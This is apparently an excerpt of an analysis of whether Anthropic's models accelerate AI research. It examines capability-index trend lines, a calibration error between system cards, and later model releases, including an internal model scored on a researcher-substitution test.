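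Most of the disagreement is about the third. Anthropic believes reaching a twofold speed-up this way would take about ten times the productivity gain it sees. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that staff working four times as fast would make progress 1.75 times as fast, which is close to the threshold, but considers it very unlikely that Anthropic's models have this effect. Staff who feel four times as productive with AI are not necessarily doing research four times as fast.

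According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, Anthropic mistakenly set the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 in the Mythos Preview card, instead of the June version that Epoch uses, and corrected this in the Opus 4.7 card. The mistake changes scores and can change slopes, so points from the two cards are not interchangeable. It doesn't change the ratio of the slopes, because shifting or stretching the whole scale multiplies both by the same factor. A nonlinear rescaling, such as the logarithm above, would change the ratio and could remove a speed-up or create one, so we can use the AECI to rule out a speed-up only if its units are constant.

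The Opus 4.7 card also suggests that the bend could be a jump by a single model rather than a change in pace. A comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the card as giving a trend of 13.6 points a year, with Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the line and Opus 4.7 just 1.0 point above it. That puts Mythos Preview about five months ahead of the trend and Opus 4.7, released nine days later, less than one month ahead.

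Telling the two apart requires more record-setting models, and Anthropic's next releases did not include any. In the card for Opus 4.8, published in May, Anthropic (2026) states that the model does not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview, and the trend line excludes such models. Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Anthropic describes as two configurations of one model, followed in June. Fable 5 scores 162.5 on Epoch's public index, half a point above the trend line for its release date, so the public data show no lasting change of pace. Opus 5 followed in July and is not more capable overall than Fable 5, according to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026).

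The index can also understate a model built for one purpose. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, discusses an internal model from Anthropic's August 2026 report that is only 1.5 AECI points ahead of Mythos 5, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well models can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, the internal model scored far above Mythos Preview's 54.8%. thezvi suspects that Anthropic left out general skills the model did not need. For a threshold about research, the score on the research test matters more, but it would barely change an average over hundreds of benchmarks.
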